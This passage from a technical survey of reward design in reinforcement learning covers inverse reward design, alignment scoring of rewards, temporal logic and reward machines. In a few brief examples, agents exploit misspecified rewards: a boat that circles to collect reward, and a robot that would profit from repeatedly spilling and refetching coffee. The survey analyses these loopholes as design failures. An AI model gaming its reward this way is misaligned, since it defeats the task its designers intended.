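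Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards with the records of American drivers and found that none required a car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest reward, a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as such a driver would be acceptable. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

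Knox and colleagues argue that a designer can help an agent learn without changing the reward that defines the task. An agent that is still learning crashes often, and a large penalty may teach it to stay parked and never improve, so a designer might choose a lenient one. Instead of keeping the penalty lenient, the designer can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

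The reviewers found no loophole as obvious as the one that kept the boat circling. They suspect that trial and error removed such cases, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward. One of the papers had a fault that is harder to spot. Its reward favored staying in the middle of the track, which is partly why the cars failed to take the best line around it.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. A designer may tune a separate shaping reward this way, because shaping is part of the solution and not of the task. A designer may also correct the task metric after watching an agent and realising that the metric was wrong.

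### Treating the written reward as evidence

Several researchers have kept the hand-written reward and tried to limit the damage when it is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and proposed that the robot infer the intended reward from it, a problem they called inverse reward design.

Their method assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps spent on grass. Write *w*\* for the intended weights, *w̃* for the weights the designer wrote and φ(ξ) for the total of each feature along a path ξ. The probability that the designer writes *w̃* is then

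P(*w̃* | *w*\*) ∝ exp(β E[*w*\* · φ(ξ)]),

where the expectation is over the paths the robot would take in the training environment if it optimised *w̃*. Designers are thus more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in training is good by their true standards. The number β sets how competent the robot assumes the designer to be. Bayes' rule turns the formula around and gives the probability of each possible *w*\* once the robot has seen *w̃*.

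The test environment was a grid called Lavaland, in which the robot had to reach a target and should have preferred dirt to grass. The designer had not thought about lava, and the training map contained none. Any weight for lava led to the same behaviour on that map, so the robot learned nothing from the one the designer wrote. When the robot later met a map with 5% lava, it considered a sample of plausible rewards, planned for the worst of them and went around the lava. A robot that took the written reward literally entered the lava far more often.

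The method worked less well when the robot had to recognise terrain through a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target squares, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good. The study had no human participants, and the researchers generated the written rewards themselves.

Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, because many participants wrote rewards that were right in some layouts and wrong in others. But the method assumes that the written reward does well where the designer tested it, and five of the 30 participants wrote rewards that failed even in the easiest layouts. It also treats mistakes as random and independent, whereas most participants shared a habit of ranking states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named such systematic errors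 as a subject for later work.

### Choosing the environments

A reward that works in one environment may fail in another, so the designer could write a separate one for each. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) treated these rewards as evidence about a single intended reward and inferred it from all of them. They tested the idea with 30 people designing rewards for grid maps and 60 designing rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. Participants set the reward weights with sliders, either for one environment at a time or for all of them together.

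Designing a reward for one environment at a time took 51.4% less time on average than designing one reward for all of them jointly. The combined reward also had 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. Some of the improvement could have come from the inference rather than from dividing the work, but the separate rewards still did better when the researchers applied the inference to the jointly designed rewards too.

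In further experiments on the grid maps, the advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five types of terrain. Both methods were easy with only two types, and with all five, each map was as hard as the whole problem. The saving in time was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

Ratner and colleagues recruited non-specialists on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and showed them the path the robot should take. The participants had to find reward weights that produced that path, whereas a real designer also has to decide what the robot should do. The robots planned their paths directly instead of learning by trial and error, so sparse rewards were not a problem.

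Dividing the work helps only if the set of environments includes the difficult ones. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes software that searches for them. The software keeps a probability distribution over what the designer might want, selects the environment where the designer's next reward should reduce the uncertainty most, and prompts the designer to revise the reward for that environment.

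They tried this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane, first with simulated designers and then with 14 robotics experts from their institution. The experts revised their rewards over four rounds. For comparison, they also worked with environments chosen at random and with crowded ones that looked difficult. Rewards revised using the environments the method chose led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, in new environments. Some of the environments it chose looked easy. One had only two other vehicles, yet the current reward made the car crash into one of them.

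A grid with food and water in opposite corners would have revealed the problem with P25's reward. Hungry Thirsty has only 12 layouts, so a designer could check them all. Driving has far too many possible situations to check, and He and Dragan's method can propose only those that its simulator can produce. The method also has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward in every candidate environment, and He and Dragan leave open how to do this efficiently when the agent has to learn its policy.

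### Scoring a reward against ranked behaviour

A designer can also check a reward without training anything, by comparing how it ranks some examples of behaviour with how a person ranks them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this comparison into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. It is Kendall's tau again, now applied to a person's ranking and the reward's ranking. If *P* pairs are in the same order in both rankings, *Q* pairs are in opposite orders and there are no ties, the score is

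(*P* − *Q*) / (*P* + *Q*).

Their example reuses Knox's driving reward, which ranks a 10% risk of crashing above staying parked, though a sensible person would rather stay parked. Adding a successful drive and a certain crash makes six pairs to compare. The two rankings match on five pairs and differ on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Potential-based shaping does not change the score as long as the examples share the same starting conditions, so designers are not penalised for shaping safely. However, the score counts every pair equally, so the 0.67 in the example does not reflect that the only disagreement would put a dangerous car on the road.

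Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. Many of the functions came from participants in Booth and colleagues' study. Given only the functions and a ranking of 12 example runs, the practitioners chose the function that trained better agents 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than guessing. With the score, they were right 93% of the time, and when they also had a chart of the rankings, 95%. They also reported a much lower mental workload.

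The ranking in this study came from the task metric, which stood in for a domain expert. Participants could therefore see from the score how closely each reward agreed with the right answer. A real expert would have to produce the ranking, and the study did not count the time this takes.

In a later, more demanding experiment, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a craft must touch down between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged pairs of video clips, 15 of which the participants could watch. All participants saw each clip's return under their current weights, and six also saw the alignment score.

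Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% of the time in the group without it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test), but the groups were very small. The group without the score had five people, and its standard error was also 20 percentage points. That is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person in that group had written a reward that worked, much of the gap would have closed.

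Participants who had the score changed their weights only slightly less often than the others (44 times on average, compared with 50), although they rated the workload 30% lower. The reward that comes with Lunar Lander succeeded every time, so even the better group fell well short of what a hand-written reward can achieve.

This led Muslimani and colleagues to have software find the weights that best match the expert's judgements. From 148 judged pairs, the software produced rewards with a success rate of 70%, statistically indistinguishable from the rate for participants who had the score. People don't choose the weights with this method, but in Lunar Lander someone still has to choose the eight features.

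Booth and colleagues suggest having people write rewards in a different form, such as reward machines. They think people may encode a task correctly more often if a structure guides them, but they did not test this. Hungry Thirsty would not be a natural place to test it, because its metric depends only on the current step and can be written with four numbers. The participants already had a way to express the task, and they went wrong by departing from the metric.

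## Stating a task as a temporal formula or a reward machine

Unlike the metric in Hungry Thirsty, the reward in the office task depends on what happened earlier. A Markovian reward therefore cannot express the task when the state includes only the robot's position.

### Tasks that no Markovian reward captures

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) keeps the environment and its states fixed and considers three ways of defining a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). A reward function captures a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. The paper proves that, under each of the three definitions, some tasks have no Markovian reward function that captures them.

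Their smallest interesting counterexample has two states, left and right, and two actions, *a* and *b*. The task is to use each action in exactly one of the states. Suppose the agent starts on the left and either action takes it to the other side. Write x for the rewards on the left and y for those on the right, so that x_a is the reward for choosing *a* on the left. One round, from left to right, then has these returns:

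| Action on the left | Action on the right | Acceptable | Return from one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* | yes | x_a + γy_b |
| *b* | *a* | yes | x_b + γy_a |
| *a* | *a* | no | x_a + γy_a |
| *b* | *b* | no | x_b + γy_b |

The returns of the two acceptable policies sum to x_a + x_b + γ(y_a + y_b), as do those of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks. Later rounds only multiply all four returns by the same factor. The reward for *b* on the right cannot depend on what the agent did on the left, but whether *b* is acceptable there does. In their appendix, Abel and colleagues add that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor does not help.

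Some inexpressible tasks are easier to imagine wanting, such as walking all the way around a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) explain in a post about the paper that whether a clockwise step is right depends on whether the agent was already moving clockwise, which can't be determined from its position.

Abel and colleagues tested how often a task has no Markovian reward by drawing random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, for small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no such reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers don't choose their tasks at random, so these shares don't show how often they would meet the problem.

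For a known, finite environment, Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It turns the task into linear inequalities between the returns of acceptable policies and those of other policies, and solves for the rewards. The designer has to list the acceptable policies, which is practical only in small environments. Abel and colleagues also found that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who writes a separate reward for each environment, as the participants in Ratner and colleagues' experiments did, may therefore be unable to merge them into one.

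All these results assume that the designer cannot change the states. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which re-examines the counterexamples, says the limits apply to rewards that are Markov "with respect to the same state space". If the state on the right also recorded the agent's last action, a reward of 1 for choosing the other action would be enough. The larger state would also allow new behaviour, because an agent that sees this record could swap the two actions from one round to the next and earn just as much. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines and linear temporal logic can both express a ranking with the same pattern as the two-state example, while Markovian rewards cannot.

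### Propositions and labels

A temporal specification starts with a set *P* of propositions. The office task needs three:

- *c*: the robot is at the coffee
- *o*: the robot is at the office
- *d*: the robot is on a decoration

The label at each step is the set of propositions that are true, such as {*c*} at the coffee or { } on an ordinary square. The labelling function *L* takes the robot's latest move, from state *s* by action *a* to state *s*′, and returns the label *L*(*s*, *a*, *s*′). Three propositions give 2³ = 8 possible labels, and the set of all labels is usually written 2^*P*.

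*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018), the first paper on reward machines, made labels depend only on the state the agent had reached. Camacho and colleagues made them depend on the whole transition, which makes it easier to refer to changes, such as movement. Propositions can also describe things other than the robot. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example "There is a cup on the table", which can become false if a person takes the cup away.

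The labels determine what a specification can distinguish. If *o* is true in every office, no formula over these three propositions can require a delivery to one particular office. A formula also cannot correct a wrong label.

### Linear temporal logic over finite sequences

As the robot moves, its labels form a sequence. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for describing such sequences. Its original form describes infinite sequences, but an office delivery ends, so the version for finite sequences, LTLf, suits it better. A formula in LTLf is either a proposition or a combination of smaller formulas. The connectives ¬ ("not") and ∧ ("and") have their ordinary meaning, and "or" (∨) and "implies" (→) can be built from them. The temporal operators, as Alechina and Logan define them in *Lecture 2*, part of a course on the subject, are these:

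| Formula | Name | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | there is a next step and φ is true there |
| ¬X¬φ | weak next | φ is true at the next step, or there is no next step |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true now or at some later step |
| G φ | always | φ is true now and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that |

A sequence satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first step. "Next" comes in two versions because a finite sequence has a last step. At that step, X φ is false and weak next is true, whatever φ is. "Eventually φ", written F φ, abbreviates "true until φ", and "always φ", written G φ, abbreviates ¬F¬φ, which means that φ never fails.

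The office task becomes

G ¬*d* ∧ F(*c* ∧ F *o*).

The formula requires that the robot is never on a decoration, and that it is at the coffee at some step and at the office at that step or later. Nesting one "eventually" inside the other expresses the order. A designer might instead write F *c* ∧ F *o*, which requires both visits but allows either order, so a robot that passes through the office and then finds the coffee satisfies it without delivering anything.

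Nesting also handles tasks with a partly free order. In the grid world modelled on Minecraft, Camacho and colleagues express "collect wood and iron in any order, then use the factory" as

F(*wood* ∧ F *factory*) ∧ F(*iron* ∧ F *factory*).

The formula implies, without stating it, that at least one visit to the factory comes after the agent has collected both materials. Some visit must follow whichever material the agent collects last, so that visit also follows the other material. For a similar task with coffee and mail, Alechina and Logan write out both orders as alternatives. This is easier to read for two errands, but ten errands in any order would need 3,628,800 alternatives.

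The meaning of "next" depends on how the software records labels. Tumova and colleagues add a new label only when the set of true propositions changes, so their formula G(*kitchen* → X *room*) requires a robot to go directly from the kitchen to the meeting room. If the software records a label at every time step, as a reward machine does, the same formula requires the robot to get there in one step. The position of "not" matters too. In one example, Tumova and colleagues print ¬G *epoxy* for a robot that should avoid an epoxy floor. The formula for staying off the floor altogether is G ¬*epoxy*, because ¬G *epoxy* requires only that the robot be off it at some point.

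### The reward machine

Formally, the kind of reward machine that the office task needs, which Toro Icarte and colleagues call a simple reward machine, is a tuple

⟨*U*, u₀, *T*, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩,

where

- *U* is a finite set of machine states (unrelated to the operator "until"),
- u₀ is the state in which the machine starts,
- *T* is a set of terminal states, which end the episode,
- δᵤ is the transition function, which takes the current machine state and the latest label and returns the next machine state,
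- δᵣ is the reward function, which takes the same two inputs and returns a number.

In the general definition, each machine state has its own Markovian reward function over the environment's states and actions. A designer could use this to penalize the robot's energy use at every step, with a different penalty once it carries coffee. Definitions also vary in smaller ways. In *RM-VLM* (2026), the machine has one accepting and one rejecting end state, and its rewards depend on its old and new states instead of the label.

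The office machine has two working states. In u₀ the robot still needs coffee, and in u₁ it has coffee and needs to reach the office. The machine also has two terminal states, "delivered" and "broken".

| State | Condition on the label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | ¬*c* ∧ ¬*d* | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | *c* ∧ ¬*d* | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | *d* | broken | 0 |
| u₁ | ¬*o* ∧ ¬*d* | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | *o* ∧ ¬*d* | delivered | 1 |
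| u₁ | *d* | broken | 0 |

In each working state, exactly one condition holds for each of the eight possible labels, so the machine always has exactly one next state. A designer who writes a machine by hand has to check this.

The conditions also settle cases that the instruction to the robot left open. In the 2018 version by Toro Icarte and colleagues, the condition for a delivery was *o*, so a robot that broke a decoration inside the office would still have earned 1. The later version requires *o* ∧ ¬*d*. The change made no difference on their grid, where no square is both an office and a decoration, but it would matter in a building with a decoration inside the office.

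### Two episodes

Suppose the building has only five squares. The start, a middle square and the office lie in a row from west to east. The coffee is north of the middle square, and a decoration is north of the office, next to the coffee. The robot starts without a map of the building and goes to the office first.

| Step | Move | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | east to the middle | { } | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
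| 2 | east to the office | {*o*} | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | west to the middle | { } | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 4 | north to the coffee | {*c*} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | south to the middle | { } | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 6 | east to the office | {*o*} | u₁ → delivered | 1 |

Steps 2 and 6 are the same move between the same two squares, with the same label, but the reward is 0 at step 2 and 1 at step 6. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Without the initial detour, the robot would have delivered on the fourth step, for a return of about 0.73.

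In a second episode, the robot goes east to the middle and north to the coffee, which takes the machine to u₁. It then goes east, onto the decoration. The label is {*d*}, the machine moves to "broken", and the episode ends with a return of 0. The office was one move south of the decoration, so this route would have taken four moves, as many as the safe one. A reward for getting closer to the office would therefore not have favoured either route.

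### From formula to machine

Software can derive the reward machine from the formula, so the designer does not have to draw it. Camacho and colleagues first translate the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which has states and transitions like a reward machine but produces no rewards. The automaton accepts a sequence of labels if the sequence leaves it in one of its accepting states. Camacho and colleagues then add rewards to the automaton.

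To see where the automaton's states come from, one can ask after each label what the rest of the sequence still has to satisfy. For the office formula there are only four possible answers:

| Still to satisfy | After *c* | After *o* | After *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬*d* ∧ F(*c* ∧ F *o*) | G ¬*d* ∧ F *o* | no change | impossible |
| G ¬*d* ∧ F *o* | no change | G ¬*d* | impossible |
| G ¬*d* | no change | no change | impossible |
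| impossible | no change | no change | no change |

Each row is a state of the automaton. The first two rows correspond to u₀ and u₁, and the third is the accepting state, because a sequence that ends there has met every requirement.

In the second step, Camacho and colleagues output a reward *r* whenever a transition leads into an accepting state, and 0 otherwise. Applied directly to this automaton, the rule has an unwanted effect. After the delivery, the automaton stays in its accepting state as long as the robot avoids the decorations, so the robot would earn another 1 at every later step. Camacho and colleagues prevent this with an extra clause:

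G(*c* → G(*o* ↔ *last*)),

where ↔ means "exactly when" and *last* is true only at the final step of a sequence. They check the formula against the history up to the present, so *last* refers to the current step. The clause requires that, once the robot has had coffee, it is at the office now and at no step in between. This holds only on its first arrival.

Alechina and Logan instead avoid the repeated reward by making success and failure terminal. The episode ends at the first delivery, so the short formula is enough. A third option is to use a version of LTL whose operators refer to the past. The designer then states that the robot is at the office now, was at the coffee earlier, has never been on a decoration and has made no earlier delivery. The software assigns the reward in the same way, by looking back over the history.

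A specification can also contain several formulas, each with its own reward. The software translates each formula into an automaton and runs all the automata in parallel as one combined machine. The machine's state records the state of every automaton, and its reward is the sum of the rewards for the formulas that the history now satisfies. Camacho and colleagues prove that this machine produces exactly the rewards in the specification. But the designer still has to decide how large each formula's reward should be relative to the others, as with a weighted sum.

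### Why the reward becomes Markovian

The machine's state summarises the part of the history that matters for the reward. The agent therefore needs to know both where it is and what state the machine is in. Combining the two gives the product process, a Markov decision process whose states are pairs ⟨*s*, *u*⟩. For a move from *s* to *s*′ by action *a*, the next pair is ⟨*s*′, *u*′⟩ with

*u*′ = δᵤ(*u*, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s*′)),

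its probability is the environment's own *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), and the reward is

δᵣ(*u*, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s*′)).

The right-hand sides of these expressions use only quantities from the current step, so both the transitions and the reward are Markovian in the product process. In the example, steps 2 and 6 now start from different states, ⟨middle, u₀⟩ and ⟨middle, u₁⟩, so a reward function can return 0 for one and 1 for the other. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy has the same expected return in the product process as in the environment with the machine attached, so standard learning algorithms apply without change.

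Both the reward and the robot's policy must depend on this memory. On the middle square, the robot should go north if it doesn't have the coffee and east if it does. If its policy depends only on the square and always gives the same direction there, the robot either never fetches the coffee or keeps returning to it. If the direction is random, the robot eventually delivers the coffee, but only by luck. If the designer had kept the memory only inside the reward program, the rewards would have been correct, but the robot still could not have acted on them properly.

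### What formulas and machines can express

A reward machine with a single working state can represent any Markovian reward, because such a reward doesn't depend on earlier steps. With more states, a machine can also give different rewards for the same move after different histories, as long as regular expressions (a standard notation for patterns in sequences) can distinguish those histories. Reward machines can therefore express sequences, loops, conditions and prohibitions.

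A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot count without limit. It can reward the third delivery by using a separate state for each number of deliveries so far, but it cannot give a reward equal to the number of deliveries when that number has no upper limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language with built-in memory to specify such rewards. Alechina and Logan mention machines with a stack or with counters, and note that two counters are enough to represent any problem a computer can solve. An ordinary reward machine also outputs fixed numbers, so it cannot represent noisy rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) addresses this gap.

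LTLf formulas can express less than finite automata can. Suppose the robot should earn 1 on every second visit to the coffee. A two-state machine can do this by switching state at each visit, but no LTLf formula can distinguish an even number of visits from an odd one. Other languages, including regular expressions and an extension of LTLf called LDLf, can express exactly what finite automata can. Camacho and colleagues consider the syntax of LDLf less intuitive than that of LTLf, so a designer who needs the extra expressive power may end up with formulas that are harder to read.

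A formula on its own also gives only a yes or no. If the environment and the policies are deterministic, each policy either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so the formula can sort policies into two groups but cannot rank three of them. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* proves that in some environment, a Markovian reward can express a ranking of policies that LTL cannot. Reward machines can express it too, since they include all Markovian rewards. Signal temporal logic, a related language, adds time limits and a score for how strongly a formula holds.

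### Tasks that never end

Some tasks have no final step. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a patrol task in which the robot visits four places, A, B, C and D, in order. Their reward machine has four states in a loop and no terminal state, and it gives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches D.

LTL over infinite sequences can also describe such tasks. G F *kitchen* means that the robot visits the kitchen infinitely often, and F G *kitchen* means that it eventually stays there forever. Tumova and colleagues also list G(*request* → F *response*), which requires that every request eventually gets a response.

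The patrol machine's rewards are discounted, so a faster patrol earns more. But a robot that visits the kitchen once a year satisfies the formula G F *kitchen* just as well as one that visits every minute, so a designer who wants hourly visits has to write that into the formula.

Formulas about infinite behavior are also harder to turn into rewards. No finite history settles whether G F *kitchen* holds, because after a million steps without a visit the robot could still start returning to the kitchen forever, and after a million visits it could still stop. An ordinary automaton, which accepts or rejects finite sequences, therefore can't be used to decide when to give the reward. Formulas that a finite history can settle, by completing the task or by breaking a prohibition, don't have this problem.

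For the others, methods use automata that accept an infinite sequence if it keeps returning to certain states. Someone must still decide when, where and how much to reward the agent in the product process. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) argues that earlier methods that guarantee an optimal policy need too much experience, and that it is unclear how to choose their key settings in practice.

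### How large the machine can become

A short formula can produce a large machine. If a robot must visit ten rooms in any order, the formula is ten clauses joined by "and", F *r*₁ ∧ F *r*₂ ∧ … ∧ F *r*₁₀, but the machine has to record which rooms the robot has visited. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of visited rooms, and each needs its own state. On a grid of 100 squares, the product process has up to 102,400 states. If the designer fixes the order of the rooms, 11 machine states are enough.

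The worst case is much larger. Software usually translates a formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same label, and then into a deterministic one. Each translation can increase the size exponentially, so the number of states for a formula of length *n* can grow roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is 256 for *n* = 3 and about 4.3 billion for *n* = 5. Alechina and Logan point out that the product process can grow just as fast. Using several formulas makes this worse, because combining their automata may multiply the numbers of states. For example, combining four ten-state automata can require 10,000 states.

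These are upper limits, and many formulas stay far below them. Camacho and colleagues report that translation tools work well in practice, and the office formula needs only four states. The ten-room task is more worrying than the theoretical limit because it is an ordinary request. Any program that checks this task has to remember which rooms are left, so its size is not a flaw of the translation.

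### Which decisions the designer still makes

In the office machine, the designer chooses only one non-zero reward, and the machine's state tracks the coffee in place of a hand-written record. Because only the delivery earns a reward, the designer has little opportunity to make P25's mistake of judging states one at a time.

It can come back if the designer adds rewards for progress. Suppose reaching the coffee earns 0.2. In the office machine the robot can collect this only once, because no transition leads from u₁ back to u₀. A more realistic machine might return to u₀ when the robot spills the coffee. If spilling and refetching takes four steps and γ = 0.99, a robot that does this forever earns 0.2 / (1 − 0.99⁴), or about 5, counted from the first cup. Fetching one cup and delivering it earns at most 1.2, so the robot earns more by repeating the loop, as the boat did by circling in the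 lagoon.

The designer still chooses the reward on completion and the discount factor, which together set how much risk the robot accepts. Suppose the floor is slippery. On one route, the robot delivers on the tenth step, but there is a 10% chance that the run ends on a decoration first. A safe route takes 14 steps. With γ = 0.9, the risky route is worth 0.9 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.35, and the safe one 0.9¹³, or about 0.25. The optimal policy takes the risky route, although the formula forbids stepping on decorations. With γ = 0.99, the values are about 0.82 and 0.88, so the optimal policy takes the safe route.

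Alechina and Logan suggest a reward of minus infinity for breaking a prohibition, which rules out the risky route at any discount factor. They state that an optimal policy for such a machine is guaranteed to satisfy the formula whenever this is possible. But if even the careful route has a tiny chance of a slip, its expected return is also minus infinity, while standing still earns 0, so the robot stays where it is, like the car whose designer set the collision penalty too high.

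The designer also chooses the events and their order, and has to anticipate cases that a person would handle without being told how. The robot might spill the coffee in the corridor, pass the office on the way to the coffee, or find a vase on the only path. The formula or machine produces some reward in each case, whether or not the designer considered it.

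## How an agent learns from a reward machine, and what it gains

A reward machine lists the events that matter and their order, but an ordinary learning algorithm receives only the reward after each move. Toro Icarte and colleagues see little reason to hide the machine from the agent, so their algorithms give the agent access to it.

### Learning on the product process

Their baseline is Q-learning on the product process. The agent keeps an estimate q(*s*, *u*, *a*) of the return from taking action *a* on square *s* while the machine is in state *u*. After a move to *s*′ and *u*′ with reward *r*, it changes the estimate by

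α[*r* + γ max q(*s*′, *u*′, *a*′) − q(*s*, *u*, *a*)],

where the maximum is over the next actions *a*′ and α is the learning rate. If the move ends the episode, the term with γ drops out.

In the six-step episode in the five-square building, the robot visits the office, goes back for the coffee and then delivers it. If all estimates start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the first five moves change nothing, because they earn nothing and lead to states with estimates of 0. The last move, going east from the middle square with coffee, has its estimate raised to 0.5. The robot learns from its first visit to the office only that arriving there without coffee earns nothing.

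### Replaying one move for every machine state

The earlier visit contains more information than that. The robot saw that moving east from the middle leads to the office, and anyone with the machine can work out what the same move would have earned with coffee. Counterfactual updates use this. After every move, the agent asks for each machine state what the next machine state and the reward would have been, and updates the estimate for that state too. For the second move of the episode, this gives two updates:

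| Machine state before the move | Next machine state | Reward | Estimate for going east |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, needs coffee (actual) | u₀ | 0 | 0 → 0 |
| u₁, has coffee (counterfactual) | delivered | 1 | 0 → 0.5 |

The robot now has an estimate for delivering coffee, although it has never held any. On the fifth move, when it steps from the coffee square back to the middle, the estimate for that step rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. After the delivery, the estimate for going east with coffee is 0.75. On its second trip to the coffee, the robot will learn that fetching it is worthwhile. Without counterfactual updates, it would learn this on the third trip at the earliest. The saving can be greater in a larger building, because what the robot learns about reaching the office while looking for coffee remains useful once it has the coffee.

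These invented experiences are accurate because the machine's state doesn't affect where a move takes the robot. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this fact to prove that Q-learning with counterfactual updates still converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions that a different policy chose.

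The method helps less when the environment's own state already records the robot's progress. If the robot walks more slowly with coffee, the environment's state must include whether it is carrying a cup. Replaying an empty-handed move in machine state u₁ then describes a robot that has fetched coffee but isn't carrying it. This never happens, so the update does no harm but doesn't help the robot learn.

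The original 2018 algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines, used the same idea but kept a separate set of estimates for each machine state. The two versions are identical when the estimates are stored in a table. With neural networks, the older version trains one network per machine state, while the newer one trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. Both versions make one update per machine state after every move, so the machine that tracks visits to ten rooms would need 1,024 updates each time. For very large machines, Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest updating only a random subset of the states.

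### One sub-policy for each transition

An agent can also split the task at the machine's transitions. In the office machine, one sub-policy would learn to fetch coffee (from u₀ to u₁) and another to deliver it. Each sub-policy earns a bonus for causing its own transition and stops when the machine changes state. A higher-level policy chooses which sub-policy to run. If the robot must bring both coffee and mail, for example, it can learn to start with whichever is closer.

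The sub-policies all learn from the same moves, and each has a nearby goal, so learning is often fast. However, each sub-policy ignores what comes after its own goal. Suppose one coffee machine is three steps from the agent and ten from the office, while another is five steps from the agent and four from the office. The sub-policy for coffee goes to the nearer machine, so the delivery takes 13 steps instead of nine. More training doesn't correct this, because the sub-policy is already optimal for its own goal.

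### Shaping computed from the machine

The machine can also supply a potential for reward shaping, so the designer doesn't have to estimate one. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small decision process in which the agent can choose any label it likes, and solve it by value iteration. In the office machine with γ = 0.9, state u₁ is one transition from the reward and has a value of 1. State u₀ is two transitions away and has a value of 0.9. They set each state's potential to minus its value, and the potential of both endings to 0. The bonus γΦ(*u*′) − Φ(*u*) is then:

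| Move | Reward from the machine | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No progress, still without coffee | 0 | 0.09 |
| Reaches the coffee | 0 | 0 |
| No progress, with coffee | 0 | 0.1 |
| Delivers | 1 | 1 |
| Breaks a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0.9 |
| Breaks a decoration with coffee | 0 | 1 |

The bonus for breaking a decoration doesn't change which policy is best. A robot that wanders forever without coffee collects 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9, as much as one that breaks a decoration at once. During learning, though, a robot whose estimates start at 0 may favor breaking decorations until it discovers that wandering earns as much. The bonus is positive because of the minus sign. With the usual sign, every bonus in the table would be reversed, and breaking a decoration would bring a penalty of 0.9 or 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues chose the minus sign to encourage progress through the machine, since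 waiting with coffee earns slightly more than waiting without it.

### What the experiments found

In their first experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues trained agents on four office tasks, ten tasks in the Minecraft-like grid and ten in a "water world", where the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. They compared their algorithm with Q-learning on the product process and with two hierarchical methods that learned one sub-policy per event. In the office, over 30 trials, their algorithm quickly learned to solve every task optimally. Q-learning had not found an optimal policy after about 50,000 steps, and the hierarchical methods settled on suboptimal ones. The algorithm also did best in the other two domains, although it is not guaranteed to converge in the water world, where it uses neural networks.

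The score in those experiments exaggerated small differences. It was the discounted return divided by the best possible discounted return, so a policy that took 104 steps instead of the optimal 100 scored 0.66 with γ = 0.9 and 0.41 with γ = 0.8. The later paper used the average reward per step, which gives the same policy 0.96.

The later experiments also included single tasks, because the first paper had led some readers to think the method worked only for several tasks at once. Counterfactual updates still beat plain Q-learning on the hardest office task, but by less than when the agent learned all four tasks together. Learning with sub-policies was faster at first but levelled off below the optimum. Machine-based shaping helped Q-learning and counterfactual updates on the grids but made the sub-policies worse, and it hurt every method in the water world.

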